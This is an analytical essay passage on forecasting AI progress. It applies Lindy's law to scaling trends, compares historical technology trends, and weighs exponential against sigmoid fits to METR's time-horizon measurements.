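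The seven further years are a median. Alexander writes "on average", but the mean under this formula is infinite, because the chance of very long survival shrinks slowly. A seven-year-old trend has a 1 in 11 chance of lasting another 70 years and a 1 in 101 chance of lasting another 700. Each tenfold increase in the longest lifetime a forecaster considers adds 16 years to the average.

This wording matters because Ord shows that the mean and the median remaining life cannot both equal the age at every age. People use the name Lindy for Gott's calculation and for two others that give different results. The mathematician Benoît Mandelbrot, who first stated the regularity clearly in 1982, was talking about the mean. His version implies that the chance of survival is the square of Gott's, which gives the AI trend a 40 percent chance of ending within two years. The writer Nassim Taleb suggested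 another model, in which a thing's health varies at random and the thing dies when its health falls too low. The chance of survival is then the square root of Gott's, which gives the AI trend only a 12 percent chance of ending within two years.

### Moving the starting date

Gott's formula uses only the trend's age, and people can reasonably disagree about when the trend began. *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, another of Alexander's essays, lists landmarks on the way to current models, including neural networks in the 1950s, the transformer (the network design behind today's language models) in 2017, chatbots in 2022 and long chains of thought in 2024. One could also argue for 2012, when a neural network won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin. The last column below runs to the end of 2035, the deadline for the sufficiency claim.

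| Starting point | Age in years | Chance of ending within two years | Chance of lasting nine more years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First neural networks, 1950s | about 70 | 3% | 89% |
| Image recognition, 2012 | 14 | 12.5% | 61% |
| Transformer, 2017 | 9 | 18% | 50% |
| Alexander's scaling era, 2019 | 7 | 22% | 44% |
| Chatbots, 2022 | 4 | 33% | 31% |
| Reasoning models, September 2024 | 2.2 | 48% | 20% |

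Picking a row in this table requires an opinion about AI. Choosing 2012 means believing that image classifiers and chatbots are products of the same process, while choosing 2024 means believing that o1 began a new one, which is roughly what Sutskever thinks and Amodei denies. The formula converts that opinion into a probability. A believer and a sceptic can therefore both say that they are treating AI as a black box, judging it only from outside, and still get 12.5 and 48 percent.

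One way to limit this freedom is to base the starting date on the claim being assessed. The returns claim is about METR's time horizon, whose trend goes back to 2019, and the broad definition of scaling counts o1 as a continuation. That favours treating the trend as about seven years old.

Even this isn't quite safe. As Alexander states it, the rule measures a trend's age from when it last changed shape, and METR's doubling time has shortened from about seven months to 3.6. If that acceleration counts as a change of shape and happened, say, 18 months ago, the chance of another change within two years is 57 percent, though that change could be a further acceleration.

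The result of Gott's formula also depends on whether the trend is measured in years or in compute. Patel's Believer says that benchmark scores have improved consistently over eight orders of magnitude of compute. At fourfold growth a year, the next two years will add 1.2 orders. Measured in compute, the chance that the trend ends in that stretch is 1.2/9.2, or 13 percent. It is hard to say which measure is right in general. A flaw in the method would presumably show up at some scale, whenever developers reached it, so compute seems better suited to the returns claim. Years seem better suited to the inputs claim, because a collapse in investment would happen on a particular date.

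### Dogs, plays and unknown risks

In *Predicting future duration from present age*, the physicist Carlton Caves (2008) argues that Gott's derivation fails. He accepts that half of all things in progress are in the first half of their lives, but says this applies to things whose ages nobody has looked up. Once someone knows that a particular thing is seven years old, its likely remaining life depends on how long things of that kind usually last, and the random-moment argument provides no further information.

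In 1999 Caves collected the ages of 24 dogs belonging to people in his department. Six were over ten years old. Gott's formula gives each of them an even chance of living to twice its age, so Caves offered to bet Gott $1,000 on each dog that it wouldn't, at odds of two to one in Gott's favour. By the formula, Gott should have expected to win $3,000 in total. Gott refused, saying "I don't do bets", and all six dogs were dead by 2008. Gott also argued that his rule applied only to a dog picked at random from the whole sample.

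Gott's defenders can point to better results. He made predictions for the 44 plays running on and off Broadway the day his 1993 paper appeared. By 2016, 42 had closed, all within his 95 percent intervals. But these intervals are very wide, and for a seven-year-old AI trend the rule predicts between about two months and 273 years more. Caves (2000) objected that almost anyone could succeed with ranges like these, and that the real test is the high probability the rule gives to very long survival.

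Ord illustrates the problem by imagining someone who guesses, in each year of every person's life, that the person will live for as many more years as they have already lived. Half the guesses will be too high and half too low, so they are perfectly calibrated. They are also terrible, since they give a baby one more year and an 80-year-old another 80.

Caves concludes that the rule is reasonable only for something with no identifiable time scale. The distribution of lifetimes must have a heavy tail, meaning that very long lifetimes are fairly common. It isn't obvious that the lifetimes of technology trends are distributed this way. Alexander assumes a suitable distribution, then asks in passing what that even means for AI.

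There is a decent reply, however, that doesn't need Gott's assumption of a random moment. Suppose the trend has the same risk of ending every year, but nobody knows what the risk is. Pierre-Simon Laplace treated every possible value as equally plausible at the start. High-risk trends mostly end early, so each year of survival is evidence that the risk is low. After seven years without a failure, the chance of ending under Laplace's rule is 1/9 in the next year and, if the trend is still going, 1/10 in the year after that. The chance of surviving both years is 8/9 × 9/10, or 80 percent. This is very close to Gott's 78 percent, and it doesn't assume that anything about AI becomes more robust with age.

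Ord adds that this works only if the risk might be arbitrarily close to zero. If war, recession and regulation together put the yearly risk at 5 percent or more, the trend has at most a 0.6 percent chance of lasting another century, whereas Gott's formula gives 6.5 percent. The difference is small for forecasts of two or three years, so Lindy's law is much more defensible for the near future than for the distant future.

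### Letting knowledge replace the default

We can rule out the longest durations by calculating the inputs they would require. Gott's formula gives the AI trend a 19 percent chance of lasting another 30 years. If the trend depends on compute growing fourfold a year, the largest training run would by then be about 10¹⁸ times bigger than today's, so 19 percent is too high.

Ruling out long lifetimes also changes the short-run forecast, because their probability is redistributed among the shorter ones. Suppose a forecaster is sure, because of limits on money and electricity, that the trend cannot last more than ten more years. If the forecaster keeps Gott's relative probabilities for the shorter lifetimes, the chance that the trend ends within two years rises from 22 to 38 percent, and the median time until it ends falls from seven years to about three.

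On the other hand, according to Alexander, forecasters who study AI progress think developers can keep scaling at the current rate for another few years, mainly by building more data centres. If they are right, the trend is less likely to end in the next year or two than Gott's formula implies. Someone who accepts both points should expect the trend to last more than a year or two and less than a few decades, a much narrower forecast than Lindy's law gives.

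The record of solar power shows that knowing something about the mechanism does not always beat a black-box rule. Alexander reproduces a chart of successive projections from the World Energy Outlook, the annual report of the International Energy Agency. The projections repeatedly had solar installations levelling off, but installations kept growing. Someone who knew far less about energy than the agency could have made better forecasts by extending the past trend.

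Experts have also erred in the other direction. Farmer and Lafond (2015) note in *How predictable is technological progress?* that forecasts of the cost of American nuclear power were too low by about a factor of three for several decades.

Forecasters have good reason to drop the default assumption that a trend will continue when they know where its limit is and why. A feeling that growth has gone on too long isn't enough. Engineers could identify the limit for steam power because the laws of thermodynamics cap the share of a fuel's heat that an engine can turn into work.

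### Which past trends does AI resemble?

Besides his solar power example, Alexander mocks the United Nations for repeatedly forecasting that falling birth rates were about to stabilise, and a team at Wharton for fitting a flattening curve to METR's data shortly before the next model exceeded it. He chose all three examples because people had predicted too early that a trend would level off, so they can't show how often such predictions are wrong.

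A sceptic could collect her own examples of trends that ended, starting with airspeed, which Alexander concedes. *The Rate of Technological Improvement before and after the 1830s* (Lienhard, 1979) gives speeds from 39.5 miles an hour for the Wright brothers in 1905 to 2,070 for a Lockheed jet in 1965. Applied in 1965, Gott's formula would have given that 60-year trend a 3 percent chance of ending within two years, but it was already practically over. Alexander puts the ceiling at about 2,200 miles an hour (3,500 kilometres an hour), only slightly above the 1965 figure.

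One bad miss doesn't refute a rule that allows for it 3 percent of the time. The cause is more instructive, because physics alone didn't end the trend, and an observer who looked only at the engineering could have overlooked the other reasons. Lienhard thought people had little motive left to go faster, because starting, stopping and turning now determined how quickly they could get anywhere. Alexander likewise says that nobody had the economic or regulatory will to develop something better.

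People who expect AI scaling to continue like to cite Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, because people have declared it finished so many times. Some of those people were partly right, since processor clock speeds stopped rising quickly in the mid-2000s even though transistor counts kept growing. Whether the trend had ended depended on which quantity they meant.

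Fusion power and flying cars are weaker examples than they look. Many people expected flying cars, but there was never a long record of measured improvement that could break. Experimental fusion reactors did improve enormously over several decades, but without producing a commercial power station. That is a warning about the sufficiency claim, because it shows that a real trend can run for a long time and still fall short of what people wanted. It is weaker evidence about how long trends last.

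Economic growth is a more discouraging comparison. Brazil's income per person grew by about 5 percent a year from 1967 to 1980 and then hardly at all until 2002. Countries that grow exceptionally fast usually slow towards the world average, so an economist would start by assuming that a boom will fade. If AI progress is more like a national boom than the fall in solar panel prices, Lindy's law overestimates how long it is likely to last.

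### What systematic studies have measured

To get beyond anecdotes, we would need a large sample of technology trends, chosen without regard to how they ended, and a record of how long each lasted. Nobody seems to have compiled one. Tsai, Berleant and colleagues (2024) found few if any earlier attempts even to systematically review the evidence on extrapolating technology trends.

Lienhard comes closest. He lists 14 technologies with the dates between which each improved at a steady exponential rate. The spans range from 17 to 520 years, with a median of about 80. These are five of them:

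| Trend | Dates | Years | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy of mechanical clocks | 1400–1920 | 520 | Electrical and atomic clocks replaced them |
| Efficiency of steam power | 1742–1850 | 108 | It approached physical and material limits |
| Speed of air transport | 1884–1967 | 83 | The motive to go faster weakened |
| Lowest achievable temperature | 1860–1936 | 76 | A new cooling method took over |
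| Components per printed circuit | 1959–1976 | 17 | The trend was still going |

None of the 14 trends ended before its 17th year, so if AI belonged with them, a seven-year-old trend would still be young. But the list favours long-lived trends, because one that ended after five years would be unlikely to appear in a history of technology. It also leaves out the kind of growth that AI most resembles. Lienhard included only improvements that depended on ingenuity, and he excluded larger turbines and taller buildings because he thought nobody really valued size for its own sake. Training a bigger model on more chips is partly growth in size, even though its purpose is a more capable system. Several of his trends were also unfinished when he wrote, so their true lifetimes are longer than the table shows.

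Farmer and Lafond instead tested how well simple extrapolation would have worked. They took cost data for 53 technologies, put themselves at successive points in the past, and projected each cost forward at its average historical rate. Some trends broke, but not so sharply or so often as to make forecasting hopeless, and the errors grew predictably with the length of the forecast. Their method treats progress as a random walk with drift, in which each year's surprise permanently shifts the path. For many purposes this is a better default than Gott's, because it doesn't force the forecaster to choose between a trend that continues exactly as before and one that stops.

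The rates differed a great deal between technologies. Solar modules became about 2,330 times cheaper between 1956 and 2013, while the price of coal showed no long-term trend over 150 years and nuclear electricity became two or three times more expensive. An average over all technologies would have been a poor forecast for any of these three, and each one's own history was more informative.

Trend extrapolation did less well in *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation* (Sood, James and colleagues, 2012), which studied 25 technologies in lighting, computer memory, displays, printers, data transfer and car batteries. It held back the last five years of data and compared ways of predicting them. On a logarithmic scale, the median error was 0.45 for exponential growth, between 0.27 and 0.31 for three kinds of S-curve, and 0.24 for assuming no change at all. The paper's own model, in which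 performance stays flat for a while and then jumps, did best with 0.20.

Over five years, a forecaster would have done better to predict no progress than to extend the exponential. This is weaker evidence against Alexander's side than it seems, because most of these technologies improved slowly and in occasional steps. By the model's estimates, the typical wait between improvements was about four and a half years, and for incandescent bulbs it was nearly 20. Only fibre optics and wireless transmission came close to the pace of Moore's law. METR's time horizon doubles more than three times a year, and if that continued, a forecast of no change would be wrong within months. As with these technologies, though, a pause in AI progress would be weak evidence that the trend had ended, because a flat year or two is normal in a field that improves in steps.

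Trends also end when progress speeds up. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress in history* examined 37 technological trends and found ten events that each delivered more than a century of progress at the previous rate. *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* found that, over long enough periods, the performance of information technology has improved faster than exponentially. The slogan about sigmoids leaves out this possibility, and Gott's 22 percent combines it with the possibility of a stall.

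### A starting probability for the returns claim

As a default, Lindy's law fits the returns claim best, because nobody can explain the link between compute and ability. For the inputs claim, chip production and construction plans are better evidence than the trend's age. The law doesn't help with the sufficiency claim, because a trend's age doesn't show what it will lead to.

At its current pace, METR's time horizon would reach the required 320 hours in about 13 months. By Gott's formula, a seven-year-old trend has an 87 percent chance of lasting that long. At the older, slower pace, reaching 320 hours would take until the deadline at the end of 2028, and the chance is about 77 percent. If we count the trend's age only from the recent acceleration, the 87 percent falls to 58 percent.

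The claim is somewhat safer than these numbers imply, for two reasons. Progress could slow down after a year and still reach 320 hours in time. The forecast is also void if compute stops growing, so one of the most likely causes of a stall can't make it wrong. On the other hand, the measured trends that Lienhard and others studied are mostly ones that lasted, and people tend to ask about a trend when it has been doing unusually well, so the present is probably not a random point in the trend.

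A 75 percent chance that the trend continues seems a fair starting point, and anything from 60 to 85 percent is defensible. This estimate already reflects the trend's survival to date, so raising it because GPT-4 turned out well in 2023 would count the same evidence twice.

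## What a fitted curve can and cannot tell

Lindy's law uses only a trend's age. Most people who extrapolate METR's time horizons also use the trend's shape. They fit a curve to the horizons of past models and extend it to predict future ones. METR fits an exponential. Other analysts have fitted nearly the same data with curves that flatten within a year or grow faster than an exponential, and several of these curves fit about equally well.

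### From test results to a trend line

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They collected 170 tasks, mostly in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity, that take a skilled person between one second and 30 hours. One three-second task is to identify which of four files is a shell script. One eight-hour task is to make a trading program run 30 times faster. The team timed professionals on most of the tasks and defined a task's length as the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts. They then ran each of the leading models from 2019 to 2025 about eight times on each task.

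METR first runs a separate logistic regression for each model, which assumes that the chance of success falls smoothly as tasks get longer:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is the length of the task, and the regression fits h and β to the model's successes and failures. When t equals h, the model's chance of success is one half, so h is the time horizon. β describes how sharply that chance falls as tasks get longer. The same curve gives the task length at which a model succeeds 80 percent of the time, which for these models was four to six times shorter than h.

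METR then plots the logarithm of each model's horizon against its release date and fits a straight line, which means the horizon grows exponentially. GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of two seconds, and o3, from April 2025, had a horizon of 110 minutes. The slope gave a doubling time of 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. The regressions that estimate each model's horizon don't use release dates, so the exponential growth is a finding rather than an assumption of the method.

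*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026), which disputes the trend, says that METR reported an R² of 0.98 for the line. R² is the share of the variation in the points that a line accounts for. The high value shows that horizons rose in an orderly way, but it hardly tests whether the growth rate changed, because almost any steady rise over such a large range gives a high R². If the growth rate had gradually doubled between the first model and the last, a straight line would still have had an R² of about 0.99 in the absence of noise.

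The pace seems to have increased. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) repeated the analysis with 228 tasks and gave a doubling time of 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024.

### Why early data cannot reveal a ceiling

A sigmoid has the formula

S(t) = K / (1 + e^(−(t − m)/τ))

where K is the ceiling and m is the midpoint, at which the curve has reached half its ceiling. The time constant τ is how long early growth takes to multiply the value by e, or about 2.7. Long before the midpoint, the 1 in the denominator hardly matters, and the sigmoid almost coincides with the exponential K·e^((t − m)/τ).

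The percentage by which a sigmoid falls below its matching exponential equals the percentage of its ceiling it has reached, as dividing one formula by the other shows. A trend at 5 percent of its ceiling is 5 percent below the exponential, and one at 50 percent is 50 percent below.

If the horizon doubles every four months, the time constant is 5.8 months, and a sigmoid develops like this:

| Time before the midpoint | Gap below the exponential | Doubling time at that moment | Ceiling, relative to current horizon |
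| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 17 months (3 time constants) | 5% | 4.2 months | 21 times |
| 12 months (2 time constants) | 12% | 4.5 months | 8 times |
| 6 months (1 time constant) | 27% | 5.5 months | 4 times |
| 0 | 50% | 8 months | 2 times |

METR's measurements are far too imprecise to show the first of these gaps. *Time Horizon 1.1* estimates a horizon of 320 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, with a confidence interval from 170 to 729 minutes. The lower end is 47 percent below the estimate, a difference nearly as large as the gap at the midpoint. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the interval for its successor, Opus 4.6, runs from 5.3 to 66 hours around an estimate of 12 hours.

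A series of models is more informative than these intervals suggest. Kwa and colleagues point out that the errors are largely shared, because an unusually easy set of tasks raises every model's horizon. They therefore trust the slope more than any single point. A slowdown should eventually appear as a longer doubling time, but a year before the midpoint, the doubling time has lengthened by only 13 percent. Changing the tasks had a larger effect, shortening the measured doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131.

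*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a web page that METR updates with new results, gives two reasons for not fitting a sigmoid: growth hasn't slowed, and small differences in early data produce very different estimates of the ceiling. The second reason is correct, but it weakens the first. If early data can't locate a ceiling, the lack of a slowdown so far is poor evidence that no ceiling lies a year or two ahead.

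### How much the horizons depend on METR's choices

In March 2026 METR published a note on how far its results depend on the analysis. The suite then had about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours, so few tasks were hard enough to show where the best models fail. Opus 4.6 was the most sensitive:

| Analysis | Horizon of Opus 4.6 |
| --- | --- |
| Standard method | 11 h 59 min |
| Counting every task under 15 minutes as a success | about 9 h |
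| Correcting for noise in the human times | 7 h 38 min |
| Using only tasks that METR keeps private | 7 h 11 min |
| Private tasks only, with the noise correction | 5 h 20 min |

In the second row, the model is credited with more successes, but its horizon falls because of the shape of the logistic curve. The curve predicts near-certain success on very short tasks. Opus 4.6 occasionally failed some of them, and the regression could fit those failures only by flattening the whole curve. A flatter curve crosses 50 percent at a longer task length, so removing those failures makes the curve steeper and shortens the horizon.

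Most of the alternatives lowered the estimate, but they change forecasts only slightly. The difference between 12 hours and 5 hours 20 minutes is 1.2 doublings, or under five months at a doubling time of four months. An error that affects all models equally shifts every forecast date by the same amount. An error in the growth rate is much worse because it compounds. Kwa and colleagues calculated that AI would reach a one-month horizon 0.6 years later if o1's horizon were half what they had measured, and 4.8 years later if the doubling time were twice as long.

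The growth rate has held up well when people vary the analysis. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for failed human attempts and for uncertainty in the human times. The horizons could move by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time always changed by less than 10 percent. One untested possibility is that METR gave its harder tasks to better professionals. It would then have underestimated how long those tasks take an ordinary professional, and the growth rate would be wrong.

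Equal steps on METR's scale may not be equal steps in ability. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, estimated how hard each of the 228 tasks was for 26 AI systems. Tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon therefore takes much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Accounting for these differences in difficulty improved their predictions on tasks they had held back.

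They don't dispute the exponential growth, and when they plotted ability directly, the result was almost identical to METR's trend. But they see no reason why tasks longer than 30 hours should follow the pattern of shorter ones. If 100-hour and 300-hour tasks are about equally hard for AI, the horizon could jump with little gain in ability. If difficulty rises steeply with length, the horizon could stall while models keep improving at the same rate. So if the curve bent, we couldn't tell from the curve alone whether the rate of improvement had changed or the relationship between task length and difficulty had.

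### The Wharton sigmoid

Ge, Bastani and Bastani, at the University of Pennsylvania, drew the flattening curve that Scott Alexander mocked. In a paper dated 4 February 2026, they fitted a sigmoid to METR's time horizons for 15 frontier models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which OpenAI released in November 2025. The curve's inflection point, after which growth slows, fell on 6 June 2025, so by their fit the slowdown had begun eight months before they published.

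They also proposed a model with two parts. A system's horizon is its base ability, which comes mainly from pretraining, multiplied by a factor for reasoning. If each part follows its own sigmoid, base ability had its inflection on 21 November 2024, and reasoning was due to reach its own on 6 June 2026. They compared the curves by mean squared error, which is the average of the squared misses:

| Curve | Mean squared error |
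| --- | --- |
| Single sigmoid | 27 |
| Two parts, both sigmoids | 204 |
| METR's exponential | 340 |
| Two parts, both flexible splines | 512 |
| Two parts, both exponentials | 2,875 |

The single sigmoid typically misses by about 5 minutes, against 18 for METR's exponential, but measuring the misses in minutes favours the sigmoid. Ge and colleagues fitted it to minimise errors in minutes, whereas METR fitted its line to minimise errors in the logarithm of the horizon. Fitting in minutes gives much more weight to models with long horizons. A 10 percent miss on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, whose horizon was 173 minutes, adds about 300 to the sum of squared errors. Predicting twice GPT-4's horizon of 5.4 minutes adds only 29, and predicting a hundred times GPT-2's horizon adds 11.

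The newest models therefore almost entirely determined the shape of the sigmoid. Their horizons rose almost linearly, from 94 minutes for o3 in April 2025 to 173 minutes in November, but a short stretch of an exponential also looks nearly straight. Fitting the logarithms of the horizons has the opposite fault, because it gives a two-second horizon from 2019 as much influence as a record set last month.

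The last row shows that the table is little help in deciding which shape is right. A curve made of two exponentials can match METR's single exponential almost exactly if its reasoning part contributes almost nothing, so it need not score worse. It scored eight times worse because Ge and colleagues fitted all the two-part curves to success rates on individual tasks, while the scores in the table measure fit to horizons. They concede that the comparison isn't fair.

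The cause proposed by the two-part model is more interesting than its score. Ge and colleagues suggest that reasoning took over as gains from pretraining faded, and that growth will stay exponential only if another breakthrough of similar size follows. They prove that multiplying several evenly spaced sigmoids produces something like exponential growth until the last one flattens. In their theorem, each technology that levels off lowers the growth rate, so doubling times should lengthen from one stage to the next, but METR's have shortened. Progress could still come in waves, but recent waves must have been bigger or closer together than the theorem assumes.

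Later models soon exceeded the single sigmoid's ceiling. A sigmoid's ceiling is twice its value at the inflection, which here falls near June 2025. METR's horizons around then were 94 minutes for o3 and 109 for Grok 4, so the ceiling is roughly 200 minutes. Seven weeks before the date of the paper, METR had already put Opus 4.5 at 289 minutes, though the interval included 200. Sixteen days after that date, METR added Opus 4.6, at about 12 hours. By then, METR's new tasks had raised some models' horizons, GPT-5's by 55 percent. Raising the ceiling by the same percentage brings it to a little over five hours, still just below the bottom of the interval for Opus 4.6.

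The two-part curve did no better. It stayed close to METR's exponential until July 2026 and then flattened. At the old doubling time, that exponential reached only five or six hours by July 2026, a level Opus 4.6 had already passed in February.

Ge and colleagues wrote that their goal was "not to establish a rigorous forecast", and they called continued exponential growth plausible. They correctly warned that the data could not exclude a plateau, and that warning still applies to any ceiling well above today's horizons. But they were wrong to date the inflection, because early data can't show where a ceiling is.

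### Four shapes through the same points

Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, makes the same point more carefully. He replaced METR's two steps with one Bayesian model, which estimates probability distributions for all the unknown quantities together. In the model, each task has its own difficulty, each AI system has an ability, and ability follows a chosen shape over time. If ability rises in a straight line, the horizon grows exponentially.

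Moss tried a straight line, a quadratic, a power law and a curve that levels off, using data up to GPT-5.2. All four fitted about equally well. These are his estimates of when three of them reach a 50 percent horizon of one month and of 125 years, a length that some forecasters associate with fully automated programming:

| Shape | One month | 95% interval | 125 years | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
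| Straight line | Sept 2028 | Mar 2028 – May 2029 | July 2032 | June 2031 – Oct 2033 |
| Quadratic | Nov 2027 | Mar 2027 – Oct 2028 | Dec 2029 | July 2028 – Mar 2032 |
| Power law | Jan 2028 | May 2027 – Jan 2029 | June 2030 | Dec 2028 – Jan 2033 |

The fourth curve almost never reaches either length. The interval in each row assumes that the curve's shape is correct, so it leaves out most of the uncertainty. Switching from the straight line to the quadratic moves the date for the 125-year horizon by about two and a half years. The choice between a curve that levels off and one that continues matters far more, but the data provide almost no evidence for either. Moss writes that this choice depends on the reader's priors.

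A METR researcher replied that the data go back to 2019 and that the curved alternatives would probably fit the earlier years badly. Moss then refitted all four shapes to the full set of models, and the shapes' scores were even closer together. The longer record also had a visible kink in 2024 that no single smooth curve fit well, because the earlier data he had added came from a period when progress followed a different pattern.

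The other dispute was about reliability. Moss had claimed that METR overstated the 80 percent horizons about tenfold because it considered only tasks of average difficulty for their length. METR's staff replied that their regressions also include unusually hard tasks, and Moss accepted that he had misdescribed the method. He still estimated 5 minutes for the most recent model they discussed, compared with METR's 42 minutes. A statistician who works with METR had built a similar Bayesian model, which gave 80 percent horizons about twice as long as METR's.

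Two similar analyses of the same tests therefore gave answers more than ten times apart. The statistician suspected that the difference came from tasks whose length researchers had estimated without timing anyone. METR estimated 26 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more this way. Moss notes that even a disagreement this large moves the forecast dates by little more than a year, because it affects all models alike.

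### Which curves predicted later models

A fairer way to compare curves is to fit them to earlier data and test them on later data. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) did this with eight curves and four measures of ability. It fitted each curve to the models released up to a past date, measured the curve's error on models released in the next six months, then moved the date forward and repeated the test.

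Epoch AI found that progress had clearly sped up since 2023 on three of the four measures, including METR's time horizon. The best predictions came from two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Progress did not accelerate on the fourth measure, WeirdML, which allows a model only five attempts at each problem and no outside tools, conditions that recent reinforcement learning hasn't focused on. Several accelerating curves predicted nearly as well as the two lines, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate.

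This is good evidence that progress accelerated, but weak evidence against a coming plateau. Six of the eight curves could only stay straight or bend upwards, and none was a sigmoid. The winning pair of lines also relied on hindsight. In mid-2024 OpenAI had not yet announced a reasoning model, so nobody could have drawn a separate line for such models.

Published growth rates allow a harder test. In February 2025 Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about an hour. Kwa and colleagues reported three doubling times in their paper, and extending each from that point for 21 months gives very different horizons for November 2026:

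| Basis | Doubling time | Horizon in November 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| METR's tasks, models since 2019 | 207 days | 8 hours |
| METR's tasks, models from 2024 | 143 days | 22 hours |
| SWE-bench Verified | about 70 days | 530 hours |
| Wharton sigmoid | – | 3 to 5 hours |

The best models actually reached 27 hours, according to METR's report of that month, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The report used new, harder tasks because METR considered the old ones unreliable for measurements above 16 hours. This makes the comparison with earlier forecasts approximate, but the differences between the rows are larger than that imprecision.

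The sigmoid's forecast was much too low, and the trend with an R² of 0.98 was too low by a factor of more than three. Even the fast end of that trend's confidence interval, a doubling time of 166 days, gives a forecast of only 14 hours. The interval reflects how precisely METR knew the average past rate and doesn't allow for a change in that rate. The 2024 trend came closest, although Kwa and colleagues had little confidence in their trend for 2024 and 2025 because it was based on only seven models. Short windows are not always better, since the equally recent trend on SWE-bench was about 20 times too high.

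People who adjusted the curves by judgment had mixed results. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) recalled that he had thought an eight-hour horizon was possible by August 2025 if developers greatly scaled up reinforcement learning. They did scale it up, but GPT-5, released that month, reached about two and a quarter hours.

In January 2026 Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast a median of 24 hours for the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40. By March, after the result for Opus 4.6, she thought this was much too conservative. The November figure of 27 hours is close to her original median. Her January forecast now looks more accurate than she thought in March, though the change of tasks makes it hard to be sure.

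The essay *METR Time Horizons*, written soon after *Time Horizon 1.1*, estimated that horizons were growing tenfold a year. It predicted slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of computing budgets and could no longer expand faster than the rest of the budget. METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months still amounts to tenfold growth a year, so the slowdown had not arrived by November 2026. This prediction deserves more attention than most sigmoid forecasts because it gives a reason for the slowdown and a date by which it should appear.

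All these curves describe tasks whose answers a computer can check. In November, METR also tested models on more open-ended work, and its staff judged none of the model-designed evaluations useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that extrapolated horizons far exceed the tasks AI completes inside OpenAI and Google. But a curve can be accurate about METR's tasks whether or not they resemble real work.

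### What a good fit is worth

The returns claim requires a horizon of 320 hours by the end of 2028. The most serious challenge to it is a sigmoid with a ceiling just below 320 hours. At today's horizon of 27 hours, such a curve has reached about 8 percent of its ceiling, so it lies about 8 percent below the exponential.

Suppose METR's measurements are usually within a factor of two of the truth, roughly the width of its confidence intervals, and that the errors follow a bell curve on the logarithmic scale. If the exponential and the most relevant alternative make predictions 8 percent apart, a new measurement that falls exactly on the exponential gives a likelihood ratio of about 1.03 in its favour. Today's excellent fit is therefore very weak evidence against that alternative, and it shouldn't move the 75 percent starting probability for the returns claim.

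The same fit is very strong evidence against low ceilings. A horizon of 27 hours makes a ceiling of 5 hours practically impossible, but it doesn't rule out every alternative to exponential growth. Sarma and colleagues note that trend extrapolation is limited in general because it assumes continuity, so it cannot predict breakthroughs or plateaus.

New measurements become more informative as the curves separate. These are the horizons, in hours, under four possible futures that all start from 27 hours in November 2026. Both sigmoids use a time constant that gives a doubling every 3.6 months in their early phase.

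| Curve | May 2027 | Nov 2027 | May 2028 | 320 hours by end of 2028? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Doubling every 3.6 months | 86 | 272 | 864 | Yes |
| Doubling every 7 months | 49 | 89 | 160 | Only just |
| Sigmoid with a ceiling of 320 hours | 72 | 154 | 239 | No |
| Sigmoid with a ceiling of 100 hours | 54 | 79 | 92 | No |

If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, the result in May 2027 will favour that curve over the 320-hour sigmoid by a ratio of only about 1.1. The ratio would be nearly 4 for the result in November 2027 and several hundred for the one in May 2028. So a successful forecast is much stronger evidence than a good fit, provided that the forecaster fixed it beforehand and the rival curves had diverged by more than the measurement error. A correct forecast of next month's model, even one fixed beforehand, is weak evidence because the curves will not have diverged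 that much by then.

A disappointing result could be harder to interpret. If the horizon were about 85 hours in November 2027, it could be doubling every seven months and just reach 320 hours in time, or it could be about to level off at 100 hours. Distinguishing between the two would take at least another six months of measurements, or other evidence about why progress had slowed.

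## From falling loss and rising scores to real ability

Forecasters want to know how much useful work AI systems will be able to do, but measuring that is slow and expensive. They therefore rely on proxies, mainly pretraining loss and test scores, which are easier to measure and usually change along with the ability to do useful work. In late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic published loss figures that they had kept secret, so outsiders can now check how closely the two proxies follow each other.

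A proxy limits how far evidence can move a forecast. Suppose test scores have a 90 percent chance of rising if some claim about real ability is true, and a 60 percent chance if it is false, because developers train their models for the tests either way. Even proof that scores had risen would then have a likelihood ratio of only 0.9/0.6, or 1.5. Weaker evidence does less. If an observation has a ratio of R for the proposition that scores have risen, and bears on ability in no other way, its ratio for the claim about ability is

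(0.9R + 0.1) / (0.6R + 0.4)

which is 1.4 when R is 10. The same chart can therefore be strong evidence for the returns claim, which METR's tests decide, and weak evidence for the sufficiency claim, which depends on how well AI does paid work.

### OpenAI's loss figures

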